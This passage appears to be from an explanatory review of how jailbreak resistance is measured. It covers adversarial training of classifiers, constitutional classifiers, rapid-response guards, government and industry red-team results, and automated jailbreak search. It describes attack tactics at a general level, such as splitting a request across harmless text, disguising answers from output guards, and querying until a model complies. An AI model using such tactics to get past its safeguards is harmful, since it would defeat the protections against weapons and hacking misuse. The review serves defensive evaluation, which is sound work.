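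The team then hardened the classifier in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote about 1,500 examples that they believed were injurious but the system classified as harmless. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased examples from this round, and the team kept about 12,500 paraphrases that the classifier still accepted, so people had to label them but not write them. In the last round, contractors rewrote about 4,900 excerpts using software that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and listed replacements in order of how far each would lower the score. The suffix search GCG picks tokens in a similar way, but here a person chose the replacement and judged whether somebody in the story still got hurt. Contractors labeled 46% of the written examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the rewrites as injurious.

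The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, both with the attack software and without it. However, the software offset most of this gain. A contractor using it against the hardened classifier needed only six minutes longer than a contractor without it had needed against the original. The added expense was also small. Thirteen minutes of a contractor's time cost about $8, so hardening added about another $8 to the cost of finding a failure.

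Hardening had no measurable effect on ordinary data. Ziegler and colleagues set the classifier to block anything it scored as at least 0.2% likely to involve an injury. On about 100,000 new excerpts, the original and the hardened classifier each missed two of 2,447 injuries, and each blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Blocking this much did little harm because the story model could generate new sentences until one passed. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

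The team later wrote that its first announcement of these results had been too positive. It had hoped for a classifier that practically never failed, but a researcher using the rewriting software took about 40 minutes to find a continuation that fooled the hardened classifier. In it, a character plainly dies of an injury, and the classifier rated it 0.10% likely to be injurious. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, often using the same few tricks, and the team had updated the classifier only once during the software-assisted round. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the contractors' examples by features particular to them. If so, much of the doubling would not apply to an attacker with a different style. The team did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, since a small model and infrequent updates could also explain the result.

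### Guards trained on machine-written examples

Ziegler and colleagues needed people to write or start every adversarial example. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write the training data instead. Their classifiers were meant to stop a chat model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The researchers start with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the guard should allow and block. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. They also use a model to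 generate new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and they add harmless conversations so that the guard learns what to let through. If the rules change, they can generate a new training set.

As Sharma and colleagues describe them, none of these steps searches for inputs that fool the current guard, so the method is closer to data augmentation than to the min-max objective. Guards trained on more data or more kinds of variation caught more attacks.

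One guard reads the request. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the methods in their 113 reports got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but it exploited a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the guard had flagged the answer.

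The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to guard against chemical weapons requests and tested it on attacks that software had composed from known techniques, including some left out of training. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the guards and less than 5% of the time with them. The guards refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But this version had faced only automated tests. The people in the bounty program spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their results don't show how well the practical version resists human attackers.

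### A successor that costs less to run

Further testing of this design found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the parts of a request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output guard didn't recognize it.

Both tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applied two attacks of this kind to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker loses accuracy by carrying out the attack, much as a spammer who has to reword an advertisement loses sales. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

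Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange" guard that reads the answer together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run than the older pair of guards. To reduce this, they added a lighter guard in front that passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final system, the lighter guard is a linear probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it calculates a weighted sum of signals the chat model already produces. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

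In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions with half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| Guard | Running cost, relative to older guards | Serious flaws found | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty program | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output guards | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% |
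| Exchange guard | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange guard | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

If the older guards added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system would add about 1%.

The gain in robustness is much less certain. If the newer guards were no better than the older ones, we would expect 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 queries, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replaced half of the test questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the older guards had a rate of only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is small.

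### Training on imitations of an observed attack

A provider can also wait for attackers to find jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that the provider notices a successful jailbreak and wants to block others like it. They took one example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. They trained a guard classifier on these and an equal number of harmless requests, and adjusted its threshold to keep refusals at about the previous level.

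Averaged over three chat models, the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the strategies, such as a different code or added misspellings, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Peng and colleagues call these altered attacks "out of distribution", but each varies a strategy the guard was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how the guard would handle a completely new strategy.

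The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. Across both groups of test attacks, the success rate was 12% when the guard trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% when it also trained on 1,000 imitations per strategy. The training worked even though many imitations failed to reproduce the original attack or asked for something harmless. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the imitations reduced attack success by about 40%.

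This kind of defence shortens the time for which an attack is useful, but it doesn't make the first successful attack take longer to find. An attacker who spent 30 hours on a jailbreak may get a day's use out of it instead of a month's. Peng and colleagues point out that this helps if each failure does little harm and the provider notices quickly, but not if a single answer is enough to cause a disaster. An attacker who knows how the provider responds might also design attacks to get around that response.

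### Expert hours against deployed models

The UK government's AI Security Institute regularly tests the safeguards of leading models by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, describes what is probably the same comparison as a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

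The time a jailbreak takes depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement to the work companies put into safeguards, such as separate guard classifiers.

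The 2026 figures are no higher. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. According to OpenAI documentation cited by the security company Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These tests concerned hacking, so they don't show whether safeguards against biological misuse have become stronger or weaker since 2025.

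The research organization FAR.AI measures the cost of an attack in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the organization's July 2026 tests, which combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them public. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and experts guided the choice of another 500. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five subjects.

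| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. Timm and colleagues found that the guidance mostly made attacks on the same weak points more effective.

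For the two models that withstood the attacks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an estimated minimum cost of $14,000. This lower bound applies only to someone who searches at random with these techniques. The tests left out all methods that adjust an attack based on the target's replies, as a skilled attacker would. If an expert costs $200 an hour, $14,000 pays for 70 hours, and the institute apparently needed far less time than that against pre-release versions of GPT-5.6.

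### Unfinished attempts

A tester who gives up after 40 hours has shown only that the attack takes that person more than 40 hours. Leaving such attempts out makes a classifier look easier to defeat than it is. The person who found the one serious flaw in Anthropic's newest guard reported spending 30 hours on it, but all participants together spent about 1,736 hours. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the total time, including unsuccessful work, by the number of classifier failures found.

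Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for that guard, so the hours spent give only a lower bound on the effort needed. If finding one took 580 hours on average, with the same chance of success every hour, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. An average much below 580 hours is therefore unlikely for people like these participants.

But the fastest attacker is a greater threat to a defender than the average one. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort, although nobody in the program had. Ziegler and colleagues likewise found worse failures than their contractors did with the same software.

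### Rewards and experience

Testers look for whatever earns the reward. Sharma and colleagues paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to seek better ones. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading by turning the question into a harmless one or producing very long answers that happened to mention the right topics. A criminal would gain nothing from these tricks, but might keep trying much longer than a bounty hunter if the prize were large enough.

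The count omits some successful attackers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need better channels for reporting what they find.

Experience also reduces the hours an attack takes. According to OpenAI, the UK institute tests OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse continuously rather than once per launch. A team like that starts on each new model with methods it developed on earlier ones. Six hours may be accurate for that team, but it leaves out the earlier work, and a newcomer would probably take longer. Experience can also hide an improvement in the guard, because testers who have improved too may still break it in six hours.

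A fair comparison of two classifiers should have the same people attack both during the same period. Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier every day, without revealing which one. This makes the doubling they measured a more trustworthy comparison than the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, although the doubling concerns a much less important classifier.

### When software does the searching

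Working time is a poor measure of an attack's cost when a person can start a search and leave it running. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute's red team, after a model refused a request, used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it complied. In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The main cost of such a search is computation, which is getting cheaper.

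AI agents that plan their own attacks could further reduce the human effort required. The number of hours testers spend is therefore informative only if they had the best tools available, and it should be reported with the number of queries and the computing cost. Ziegler and colleagues' table, which has separate columns for contractors working with and without software, is a good template. A third column could show what an agent achieves on its own.

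Defenders can also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 and extended its safeguards to cover them. It reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't measure how many hours an expert would need to find a jailbreak, because an expert can try attacks that aren't in the tests.
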